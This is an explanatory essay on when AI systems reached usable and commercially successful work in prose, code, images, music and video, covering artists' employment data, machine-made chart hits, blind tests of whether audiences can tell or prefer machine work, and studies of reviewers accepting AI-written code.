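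There is little evidence of what the wider public expected. Sherman mentions an online poll by the jobs site Monster.com in which many people thought computers could not replace them at work. This fits a general tendency to think one's own work is safe. But because respondents were judging their own jobs, the poll does not show how safe the public thought art was from automation.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to succeed at art sooner than some other forecasters did. He based his forecasts on the steady growth of computing power, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2019 machine artists would be emerging in all of the arts and that people would take them seriously. If the image generators of 2022 mark the turning point, his date was a few years too early, a smaller error than expecting creative work to remain beyond machines for decades. However,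 he treated the arts as a group and did not predict the order in which machines would master them.

### The authors' reappraisal

In 2023 Frey and Osborne revisited their paper, asking, according to Fortune (2023), whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects. Their answer, *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, kept much of the old conclusion. According to the University of Oxford's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, but added that generative AI makes content easier to produce, so creative professionals might face more competition and lower wages. They also expected companies to hesitate to use it where mistakes are costly or irreversible.

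The reasoning had changed more than the conclusion. In 2013 the bottlenecks were engineering problems, and creative intelligence was one of the things engineers could not build. The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts* summarizes the reappraisal as finding that significant bottlenecks remain in the "deployment" of the technology and will prevent it from replacing people completely. The title of an accompanying opinion piece, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Osborne), sums up the reappraisal's position.

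This defense is partly fair. Frey and Osborne had labeled a job automatable only if a machine could do all of it. An illustrator also finds clients, interprets vague instructions and negotiates fees, so a program that draws well does not by itself make 4.2 percent the wrong figure for the whole occupation. Their forecast about artists' jobs could still prove right, but the reason they gave for it, that computers would lack creative intelligence, was wrong.

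### What has happened to artists' jobs

The best test so far of the forecast about jobs is *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, a study by Christos Makridis, a researcher at Gallup and Arizona State University. He uses American data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI. He measures exposure with an index, published in 2024, that estimates the share of a job's tasks a language model could plausibly do or help with.

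Set beside the 2013 figures, the index almost turns the order of the artistic occupations upside down.

| Occupation | Automation probability, 2013 | Exposure score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 1.5% | 0.54 |
| Producers and directors | 2.2% | about 0.50 |
| Art directors | 2.3% | about 0.50 |
| Choreographers | 0.4% | about 0.28 |
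| Craft artists | 3.5% | about 0.27 |
| Actors | 37% | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 13% | 0.04 |

The two columns measure different things, because a job counts as exposed even if AI only assists with it. Still, Frey and Osborne rated composers and animators as far safer than actors and dancers, and by 2024 the tasks of composers and animators overlapped most with what the software could do. Choreographers are the main exception, scoring low on both measures.

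Earnings in the artistic occupations more exposed to AI followed much the same path as in the less exposed ones. The estimated effect of exposure was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some highly exposed occupations had weaker employment growth in 2023, but the differences were modest. In the Gallup surveys, about one artist in four reported using AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and artists were especially likely to use it to generate ideas.

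So far, the prediction that artists' jobs would survive seems to have held up better than the belief about machines it was based on, but the evidence has gaps. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*, Makridis acknowledges that the standard errors were high and that the data come from the technology's early days. A noisy estimate near zero is consistent with either moderate harm or moderate benefit. The index was built around language models, so it may understate how exposed illustrators are to image generators. Comparing one group of artists with another would also miss any loss that affected all of them equally. The data stop in 2024, before Deezer began counting tens of thousands of machine-made tracks a day.

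Frey and Osborne's newer warning, about competition and lower wages, is harder to dismiss on these figures than a warning about mass unemployment. Census data, which include the self-employed, show that artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024. Their total hours rose more clearly and stayed high. If hours grew faster than earnings, these artists were making less per hour, as one would expect when more people can produce the same kind of work. ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because hours began rising in 2022 and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30 of that year.

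## In what order did images, prose, code, music and video arrive?

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers had been using an AI coding assistant for more than a year, and anyone with a computer could generate pictures. Songs and video came later. The table shows when each medium met two of the four standards for mastery: usable work and commercial success. It doesn't cover whether people can tell the results from human work or whether they like them better.

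| Medium | Usable | Commercially successful |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | June 2020 with selection and editing (GPT-3); November 2022 on a plain request (ChatGPT) | Marketing copy by 2022; no secure date for a novel |
| Code | June 2021 for fragments (Copilot); March 2023 for small complete programs (GPT-4) | February 2025 (a browser game) |
| Images | April 2022 for selected users (DALL-E 2); July and August 2022 for anyone (Midjourney, Stable Diffusion) | October 2018 for one auction; June 2022 for a magazine cover |
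| Music | December 2023 (Suno) | August 2024 (German Top 50); November 2026 (number 1 in South Korea) |
| Video | December 2024 without sound (Sora); May 2025 with sound (Veo 3) | July 2025 (YouTube channels) |

Each date marks an early clear case, so the true date could be earlier. Several cells hold two because the date depends on how much sorting, editing or human-made material is acceptable.

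### Prose

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages, in February 2019. OpenAI estimated that it produced reasonable passages about half the time on subjects common in its training text. Its best-known sample, a news story about unicorns that spoke English, took ten attempts. OpenAI held back the full version until November because it feared misuse.

GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected developers in June 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. That September the Guardian printed an opinion piece under a headline saying that a robot had written all of it. By a generous standard this was usable prose, although the editors had assembled it from the best parts of eight versions the model wrote. They said it took less time to edit than many pieces by human contributors.

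GPT-3 was also awkward to instruct. It continued text, so a request for a poem might produce a list of further requests. OpenAI corrected this in later models with further training. ChatGPT, the best known of them, wrote a passable letter, essay or short story when asked, so its release in November 2022 is probably the better date for the arrival of short prose.

### Code

In June 2021, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. Its model, Codex, was a version of GPT-3 with extra training on public source code. OpenAI tested Codex on 164 small Python problems and reported that it solved 28.8 percent at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one correct solution for 70.2 percent.

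Programmers found code generation useful well before it was reliable. GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022 and reported that, in files where programmers had turned it on, it was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in popular languages such as Python. The programmers still decided what the program should do and fitted the pieces together.

Complete programs came later. When OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023, Greg Brockman, its president, photographed a rough sketch of a website in a notebook, and the model wrote a working page from it. The ICPC, the leading university programming contest, sets hard problems that have short solutions. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final, and the best human team solved 11.

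Large programs followed in 2026. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. It also defined almost everything the new program had to do, so the work was closer to translation than to writing a program from scratch.

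### Images

Machines could generate images years before they could generate a specific image on request. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. Each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. The first results were small, blurry digits and faces. By early 2019 the website This Person Does Not Exist was showing a new, convincing face at every visit, but visitors could not request a particular one.

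OpenAI's first DALL-E made images from written descriptions in January 2021, but the public could not use it. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022, with access limited to a few hundred people. Midjourney opened its service to everyone in July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which people could download and run on their own computers.

Commercial use began almost at once. In June 2022 Cosmopolitan published a cover that the artist Karen X. Cheng made with DALL-E 2, and that summer Jason Allen won the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture from Midjourney. Each tried many text descriptions before settling on an image, rather than drawing one.

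The earliest sale is much older and fits the sequence badly. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, having expected at most $10,000. The French collective Obvious had made the smudged portrait with a GAN. The buyer was presumably paying for a historical curiosity, since nobody could have ordered a portrait from that program and few people would have wanted one for its looks. Commercial success is usually the hardest of the four standards to meet, but here it came before usability because the attraction was that a machine had made the portrait.

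### Music

MuseNet, which OpenAI released in April 2019, wrote four-minute pieces for up to ten instruments. Like the program behind the *Illiac Suite* of the 1950s, it produced notes for something else to play. A year later, OpenAI's Jukebox generated the sound itself, including rough singing. OpenAI reported that a minute of audio took about nine hours to produce and that the songs lacked larger structures such as repeating choruses.

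In December 2023, the Massachusetts company Suno opened a website that turned a typed description into a song with vocals within about a minute. Its competitor Udio opened in April 2024. A few weeks later, the producer Metro Boomin built a track around "BBL Drizzy", a parody soul song that the comedian Will Hatcher had made with Udio. Hatcher wrote the lyrics and Udio generated the rest, as happened with many of the later AI-generated hits.

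### Video

In autumn 2022, Meta showed Make-A-Video and Google showed Imagen Video. Both turned a sentence into a few seconds of silent, unsteady footage, and neither company let the public use its system. The startup Runway began selling clips of similar length in 2023.

OpenAI's preview of Sora in February 2024 included shots up to a minute long. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora made mistakes, such as showing a cookie with no bite mark after someone had bitten it. When OpenAI released Sora to the public in December, clips could last up to 20 seconds and still had no sound. Google's Veo 3 added speech, sound effects and music in May 2025.

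The next month, the betting company Kalshi ran a generated commercial during the NBA Finals. Its maker, PJ Accetturo, said it cost about $2,000 and took 300 to 400 attempts to get 15 usable clips. That is a lower success rate than OpenAI had claimed for GPT-2's passages on familiar subjects, but the commercial was still very cheap compared with hiring actors and a film crew.

### The first machine-made hits

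Generated songs started to reach large audiences about eight months after Suno opened. In August 2024, "Verknallt in einen Talahon", by the German producer Josua Waghubinger, entered the German Top 50 at number 48. He wrote the lyrics and used Udio to generate the music and the voice.

More AI music followed in 2025, as Billboard reporter Kristin Robinson described in Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*. She first noticed a song called "A Million Colors" near the top of TikTok's viral chart in June. In July, the Velvet Sundown, a fictitious band, passed a million streams within weeks. Xania Monet, a singer the Mississippi songwriter Telisha Jones created with AI, followed in September.

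In November "Walk My Walk", by Breaking Rust, a cowboy who also does not exist, reached number 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. It was the first generated song to top that chart, according to The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated*. Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* notes that Monet had already topped the equivalent R&B chart.

Leading this chart is weak evidence of popularity, because it ranks paid downloads when most people now stream their music, and a few thousand sales can be enough to win. According to Newswav's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now*, a different song led the chart in an early October bulletin with 3,000 copies sold. "Walk My Walk" cost 99 cents, so anyone with about $3,000 could have bought the top place in a week like that, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Morgan Wallen,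 a human singer, led the main country chart at the time.

The same doubt applies to "Celebrate Me", a song by the AI-generated singer IngaRose. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reported it at number 1 in April. The newsletter Generative AI Art (2026) noted that bulk purchases can push a track up the download rankings even when it has few streams.

### "Rubberz" and the US Top 40

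The Hot 100 is harder to manipulate because it combines sales with streaming and radio play. When "Rubberz" was at number 63, Audible Treats (2026), the publicist for the rapper Fenix Flexin, claimed that the song had more than 45 million streams and ranked number 24 on rhythmic radio. The song later reached number 58. A publicist will choose flattering numbers, but $3,000 would not buy that many streams and that much airplay.

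It is harder to establish how much of the song came from a machine. Fenix Flexin released it in early June 2026 and by June 12 was denying that it was AI-generated, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026). In late July the producer Medasin argued in a series of videos that Treblo's program had generated the whole song. He reproduced its vocal style with the program and noticed that the name of one audio snippet contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix Flexin posted the separate vocal and instrumental tracks in response, as proof of his work. Medasin then showed that ordinary software can split any finished song into such tracks, and the rapper eventually deleted his video, Stereogum reported.

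His admission in August was partial. In a reply that Catlin quotes, he insisted that AI "had nun to do with the recording process" and defended it as a tool. Medasin thought he had layered his own voice over a generated track. If so, "Rubberz" is not purely machine-made, but the evidence suggests that the melody, the arrangement and the distinctive voice came from the program.

By early August, no generated song was known to have climbed higher or entered the US Top 40, though an artist who hid the software more carefully could have done either without anyone noticing. The clearest success since then came in another country.

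### Number 1 in South Korea

"The Adult I Dreamed Of", an AI-assisted rock ballad released under the name MEOMURU on 23 June 2026, spread as background music for short videos. By mid-October it was number 3 on the Top 100 of Melon, South Korea's most closely watched chart (The Straits Times, *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts*, 2026). It reached number 1 on 13 November and stayed there for more than a week. The previous AI-assisted song to make the chart had peaked at number 89 only months earlier (Pyo, *AI music tops local chart*, 2026).

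Unlike "Rubberz", it had no famous name attached. Its makers, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, had composed for Korean singers for a decade but had no established fans of their own. They disclosed the generated vocals in the album description.

Accounts differ on what Suno did. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) credits it with the vocals alone, while The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) calls the song the first Melon number 1 whose composition and vocals both came from AI. According to Pyo, whose account is the most detailed, the two men devised the idea and wrote the lyrics, and Suno produced the melody, arrangement and singing. The men then refined the melody and chords and corrected the voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation. Suno would have had to do much more if they had given it only a one-line request.

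On 29 November the song also won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television contest in which K-pop groups compete with their new releases. Pyo (2026) reports in *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show* that it scored 4,997 points against 4,834 for the girl group ILLIT. Digital music accounted for 4,883 of the song's points, and radio and television play for 113. It earned one point from viewers who voted in advance and none for album sales, social media or live voting. People evidently wanted to hear the song, but the performer had almost no fans to vote for it. The win fits a forecast that machines would write hit songs, but not a forecast that they would replace pop stars.

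### Uploads, listening and chart rules

The supply of generated music has grown faster than its audience. In November 2025, Deezer was receiving about 50,000 wholly generated tracks a day, or 34 percent of all uploads. By April 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 a day, or 44 percent, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July the share passed half, according to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026), and the daily number reached about 90,000, according to RTL's interview with Deezer's chief executive, *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). By October, Deezer had detected more than 42 million generated tracks in total, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

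These figures imply that other uploads came to roughly 97,000 a day in November 2025, 95,000 in April and somewhat under 90,000 in July. Most of the generated tracks therefore seem to have added to what people were already uploading, though the other uploads may have fallen slightly.

Listening to generated tracks rose too, from about 0.5 percent of streams in November 2025 to between 1 and 3 percent in April. Deezer judged 85 percent of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that share held, genuine listening was between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Even so, Deezer reported in November 2026 that 57 percent of people had at least one wholly generated track in their playlists, while 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

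Some of the organizations that run charts responded by changing who may enter:

- **Sweden.** In January 2026 the official chart excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min", a folk-pop song that had topped Spotify's Swedish ranking, after it emerged that the song was partly AI-made, as reported by Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*.
- **The record labels.** In July the three largest companies and several independents proposed three conditions for any recording made with generative AI. The tool must have a proper license, the recording must be substantially human-made, and nobody may have inflated its streams. The IFPI, the industry's international body, promised to apply them to the charts it runs, according to Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*.
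- **Australia.** Since 28 August the ARIA charts have barred wholly generated tracks but accepted songs in which AI plays a supporting role, as Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) explains. ARIA requires such songs to be substantially human-made, without saying exactly what that means.

Melon and two other Korean music services refuse to accept tracks generated solely from a typed prompt, so a wholly generated song could not have reached number 1 on Melon, no matter how much people liked it.

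These rules make it harder to date a capability by the commercial standard. Until 2026, a generated song's absence from the charts meant that not enough people had played or bought it, or that nobody had recognized it as generated. In Australia, it may now mean that ARIA removed it. The labels' first condition could exclude a song that people mostly wrote themselves, if the program they used lacked a license. Chart rules also complicate the 2019 survey's forecast for a hit song, which required the song to reach the US Top 40.

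### Books and films

Machine-written books also reached a bestseller list early. In June 2023 Vice reported that nonsensical generated books had flooded one of Amazon's Kindle rankings for young adult romance. The novelist Caitlyn Lynch counted only 19 real books among the top 100. The generated books' rankings proved very little, because automated accounts had probably paged through them to collect royalties, much as fake listeners do on Deezer. In September Amazon limited authors to three new titles a day.

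Established publishers were more cautious. Pushkin Industries released *Death of an Author*, a short murder mystery, in 2023. The journalist Stephen Marche produced it with three AI programs. He estimated that they wrote 95 percent of the words, but he planned the plot and chose which passages to keep. In January 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, and said that about 5 percent of her novel came word for word from ChatGPT. She later explained that those passages were an AI character's replies.

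None of these cases is a bestselling machine-written novel, but they end in early 2024, so they cannot rule out a success in 2025 or 2026. Such a book might also be hard to recognize, because bestseller lists count copies and do not record whether a machine wrote them. The sound of "Rubberz" and a filename revealed that a machine had made it, and a typescript may offer no comparable clue.

Short prose has a better commercial record. Jasper, a company that used GPT-3 to write advertising copy, raised money in October 2022 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Businesses were paying for machine-written text before ChatGPT was released, but they were paying for a writing tool, and they used it for text such as product descriptions, which people don't buy to read for pleasure.

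In film and television, machines produced individual shots before whole works. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said in July 2025 that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* contained the company's first finished AI-generated footage, which showed a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said it took a tenth of the time conventional effects would have taken. Viewers were watching for the series as a whole, so its popularity is little evidence of how they felt about that footage.

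Entirely AI-generated video attracted an audience online. The Guardian found that 9 of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated material. Most of the videos were short and strange, and none needed a plot that stayed coherent for 90 minutes.

Cinemas, like charts, can refuse a work for reasons unrelated to its quality. In June 2024 the Prince Charles Cinema in London cancelled the premiere of *The Last Screenwriter*, which had human actors and a script by ChatGPT, after customers complained. Neither that film nor the YouTube channels show whether a generated feature could fill a cinema, and this remained unknown for the systems that followed Veo 3.

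### The order at each threshold

Machines produced usable work first in prose, then in code, images, music and video, if fragments count as usable and a person may choose among several attempts. GPT-3 met this standard for prose in 2020, Copilot for code in 2021 and DALL-E 2 for images in 2022.

The order of the first three changes if the machine must produce a finished piece for anyone who asks. Images then come first, in the summer of 2022, followed by short prose that November and small complete programs the next spring. This is close to what Altman noticed when he compared DALL-E 2 with Copilot. But the gaps are only a few months, and they partly reflect when companies chose to open their services. OpenAI, for example, could have trained GPT-3 to follow instructions sooner.

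If only large works count, the order changes again, and code is probably first. By July 2026 one engineer working with a model could rewrite a program of half a million lines, while the clearest successes in the other media were single pictures, songs, short texts and video clips.

At the commercial threshold, the order is images, music, code and video. Prose comes near the front if advertising copy counts, but last if only a bestselling novel does. The date for code comes from a flight game that the Dutch developer Pieter Levels built in February 2025, mostly by instructing an AI code editor. He reported that it was earning about $87,000 a month within weeks, though like Fenix Flexin, he already had a large following. Software companies had been selling products that contained some machine-written code since at least 2022, and if those count, code moves ahead of music.

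Images arrived before music, and music before video, at both thresholds. The only doubt is about music and video, because Runway was selling silent clips of a few seconds some months before Suno opened its website. A forecaster could have ranked these three media correctly without defining mastery, but could not have placed prose or code, because each can come first or close to last depending on which reasonable definition is used.

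## Can audiences tell machine work from human work, and which do they prefer?

Blind tests can show whether people notice that a machine made something, and whether they like it better than human work when they don't know its origin. Product launches and sales charts can show only when machine work became usable and commercially successful. In the usual blind test, a judge looks at one work at a time and answers "human" or "machine", so someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

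### Poems and stories

In a widely reported study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked people with no expertise in poetry to tell poems by well-known poets from poems by ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now four years old. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, each of the 1,634 participants read five real poems by one writer, such as Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five that ChatGPT had written in that writer's style.

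Readers asked to tell machine-written poems from human ones were right 46.6 percent of the time. Over 16,340 answers, that is too far below 50 percent to be chance. Readers noticed some difference between the two sets but misread it, judging the machine's poems to be human-written more often than they did the human poems.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated the machine's higher, according to Nature Asia. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked these poems because they are more direct and easier to understand. Ernest Davis was unimpressed by the machine's poetry, and discusses both experiments in his reply, *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two views are compatible, because a plain poem may please someone who finds Eliot obscure but bore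 someone who reads poetry every week.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested two groups of readers: 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. For each of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, three of the writers and three language models each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed description of the new passage's content.

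Readers then saw a human passage and a machine passage side by side and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that imitated it more closely. The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, but they never judged their own work.

The models first worked from the instructions alone. The researchers then gave one of them, GPT-4o, extra training (fine-tuning) on the complete works of 30 living authors, producing a separate model for each. The table gives the share of comparisons that the machine won.

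| Judges | Better written, instructions only | Better written, fine-tuned | Closer in style, instructions only | Closer in style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The fine-tuned figures come from the paper, and the others follow from its odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than the percentages do. For example, the trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned models' style has an odds ratio of 8.16, but it is more natural to say that they chose the machine about 2.85 times as often as the human. The odds ratio is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the machine (74 to 26, or about 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human (26 to 74, or about 0.35), which squares the 2.85.

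When the machine was given only instructions, the experts usually rejected its prose, while general readers mildly preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's prose. General readers also agreed with one another much less than the experts did. In judging the quality of the first set of passages, general readers scored 0.08 and the experts scored 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A majority of general readers can therefore favor the machine's prose even if they have little shared taste.

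The human passages were also imitations, so a model imitating Atwood was compared with someone paid $75 to sound like her, not with Atwood herself. The instructions supplied the events, so the experiment did not test whether a model could think of a story worth telling, and 450 words is too short to show whether it could sustain one. The 58 percent figure is also based on only 30 machine-written passages, one from each fine-tuned model.

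Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a much larger blind quiz in the New York Times that had a similar result. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54 percent preferred the machine's.

### Pictures

In 2024, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to sort 50 pictures into human art and machine art, and about 11,000 did. Their median score was 60 percent, according to his post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The human works included paintings by Gauguin and Basquiat as well as recent digital art, and many of the machine-made ones came from hobbyists who sent him their best work.

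Alexander chose the pictures to make the test hard. He threw out machine images with garbled text or misshapen hands, avoided human works with giveaways such as legible lettering, and mostly left out images in DALL-E's default style, which he thought everyone recognized. He says the test shows that people struggle to tell the two apart by subtle differences in style and quality. People looking at unselected images would have more clues.

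Many participants judged by style. If each style had contained equal numbers of human and machine pictures, they would have called about 75 percent of the pictures in 19th-century styles human, but only 31 percent of the digital art. They took all the machine-made Impressionist paintings for human work, and the only human one, a village scene by Gauguin, for machine work.

The two pictures that participants most often named as their favorite were machine-made, as were six of the top ten. Alexander wondered whether people just liked Impressionism, which had more machine-made examples than human ones. When he removed the Impressionist pictures, human works took the first two places and machine works took four of the top ten. The preference for machine art was slight and depended on the mix of styles.

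Expertise helped a little. Professional artists scored 66 percent, and those who also hated AI art scored 68. Five of the 11,000 participants got 49 of the 50 right, a score that guessing would almost never produce, even in a group that large. One digital artist said a picture of a ruined gateway was recognizably machine-made because its many details had no logic, whereas human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be.

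Machine-made pictures have since become harder to spot. Americans could identify images from early Midjourney models about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent, according to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62 percent were correct. Players did best with portraits and worst with landscapes.

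The gap between 62 and 54 percent may come from the choice of pictures as much as from the models. The drop from 71 to 54 percent in Das's analysis is better evidence of progress, because both figures come from the same analysis, one for older models and one for newer ones.

### Songs

Deezer's 97 percent figure is based on three rock tracks. The only human one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). A recording that old is an odd choice to represent human music, since its sound could bias modern listeners toward either answer. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes itself as the streaming service that detects and labels generated music, and labels matter more if listeners can't hear the difference.

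*Echoes of Humanity*, an academic experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, is a better guide. It used songs that people had made with Suno outside the study, so the researchers could not pick the most convincing output. But listeners could compare each generated song with a human one, which helped most when the two were similar. Someone who hears one unfamiliar track on a playlist has no such comparison and probably does worse.

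Neither experiment measured which songs people liked. The best evidence on that is still *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, in which listeners preferred Suno's songs to freely licensed human recordings. The study collected about 15,000 comparisons from about 2,500 people. The 2016 survey's imitation-song milestone described experienced fans judging an imitation of a particular singer, and none of these studies tested that.

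### Video clips

Runway, which sells video generators, tested its own newest model in *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026. The 1,043 participants each watched 20 five-second clips, ten real and ten generated, and judged them correctly 57.1 percent of the time. Runway made each generated clip in a single attempt, whereas Alexander selected the best results.

The test also favored the model because Runway had it continue from the first frame of a real clip, so the camera, lighting and scene were real at the start. Five seconds also leaves little time for the mistakes that gave away earlier systems, such as an object that changes when someone handles it. Viewers did better with faces, hands and human actions, at 58 to 65 percent, and worse than chance with animals and architecture.

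Runway reported that over 90 percent of people could not reliably tell the difference. It counted people as able to tell only if they got at least 15 of 20 answers right, a score few would reach by luck, and 99 people met that threshold. But on so short a test, a viewer with real skill can easily miss it. Someone who can judge 65 percent of clips correctly would score below 15 about three times in four.

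If every viewer had the same 57.1 percent chance of judging each clip correctly, about 8 percent would have passed, close to the 9.5 percent who did. The headline figure therefore reflects the length of the test more than what viewers can see. The overall accuracy is more informative, and over nearly 21,000 judgments it was slightly but clearly better than guessing. Runway did not ask which clips people preferred.

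### Code

Programmers care less about who wrote a program than about whether it works and others can maintain it. The closest thing they have to an audience is the colleague who reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Merged pull requests per engineer rose slightly more, by a factor of 2.31.

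The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if the new code had been much worse. AI-authored changes were merged at the same rate as others, even though they were larger.

Not all of the doubling came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, to remove company-wide effects, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. The company had also given its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so it is closer to a best case than an average one.

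Getting a pull request accepted also became easier over the same period. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of this work. As He and colleagues acknowledge, counts of reversals miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

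Other studies give more reason not to equate merging with quality:

- In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make programs faster produced no significant gain or made them slower.
- Developers merged 73.5 percent of the AI-written changes in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026). These changes were meant to tidy code without altering what it does, yet many of the merged ones set off new warnings in an automated quality checker.
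- In *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), developers merged 238 of 387 AI-written changes to the files that control how software is assembled, mostly as soon as the automated checks passed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a blind review that is closer to the tests in the other media. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 machine-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes addressed real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code by running tests on it, and 265 of the changes had passed those tests.

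Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68 percent of these. Even relative to that baseline, they would have rejected roughly half of the machine's changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

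The comparison somewhat favors the human code because developers had usually revised it after feedback, whereas the models had one attempt. A maintainer may also have recognized an old change. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so all the models reviewed are more than a year old.

### When people know a machine made it

People often rate the same work lower when they believe a machine made it. Porter and Machery divided the 696 people who rated poems into three groups, telling one that a person had written the poems, another that a machine had, and the third nothing. Those told that a machine had written the poems rated them lower on 13 qualities than those told that a person had, regardless of who had actually written them, Nature Asia reports.

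PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes five experiments, with thousands of participants in total, in which researchers varied the writing. They used poetry and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and stories about people, aliens and robots. None of these changes consistently reduced the penalty against AI-generated writing.

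In a more recent experiment reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories higher, yet still placed more value on human authorship. The higher ratings could reflect the particular stories, since there were only three of each kind. The effect of being told who wrote a story is harder to dismiss, because researchers can attach either label to the same text.

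Programmers also judge machine work more harshly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about code changes that had already passed automated checks. Of those surveyed, 79.5 percent were willing to accept added tests without further explanation if a human had written them, but only 61.5 percent if AI had. For changes that reorganize existing code, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing.

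Rating work lower because it is labeled machine-made may not be prejudice. A reviewer who has read METR's results has good reason to trust passing tests less when a machine wrote the code. Someone who has read a poem doesn't have that reason, since everything needed to judge it is on the page. The label presumably matters to that reader because they value knowing that a person meant the poem, and a blind test deliberately withholds that knowledge.

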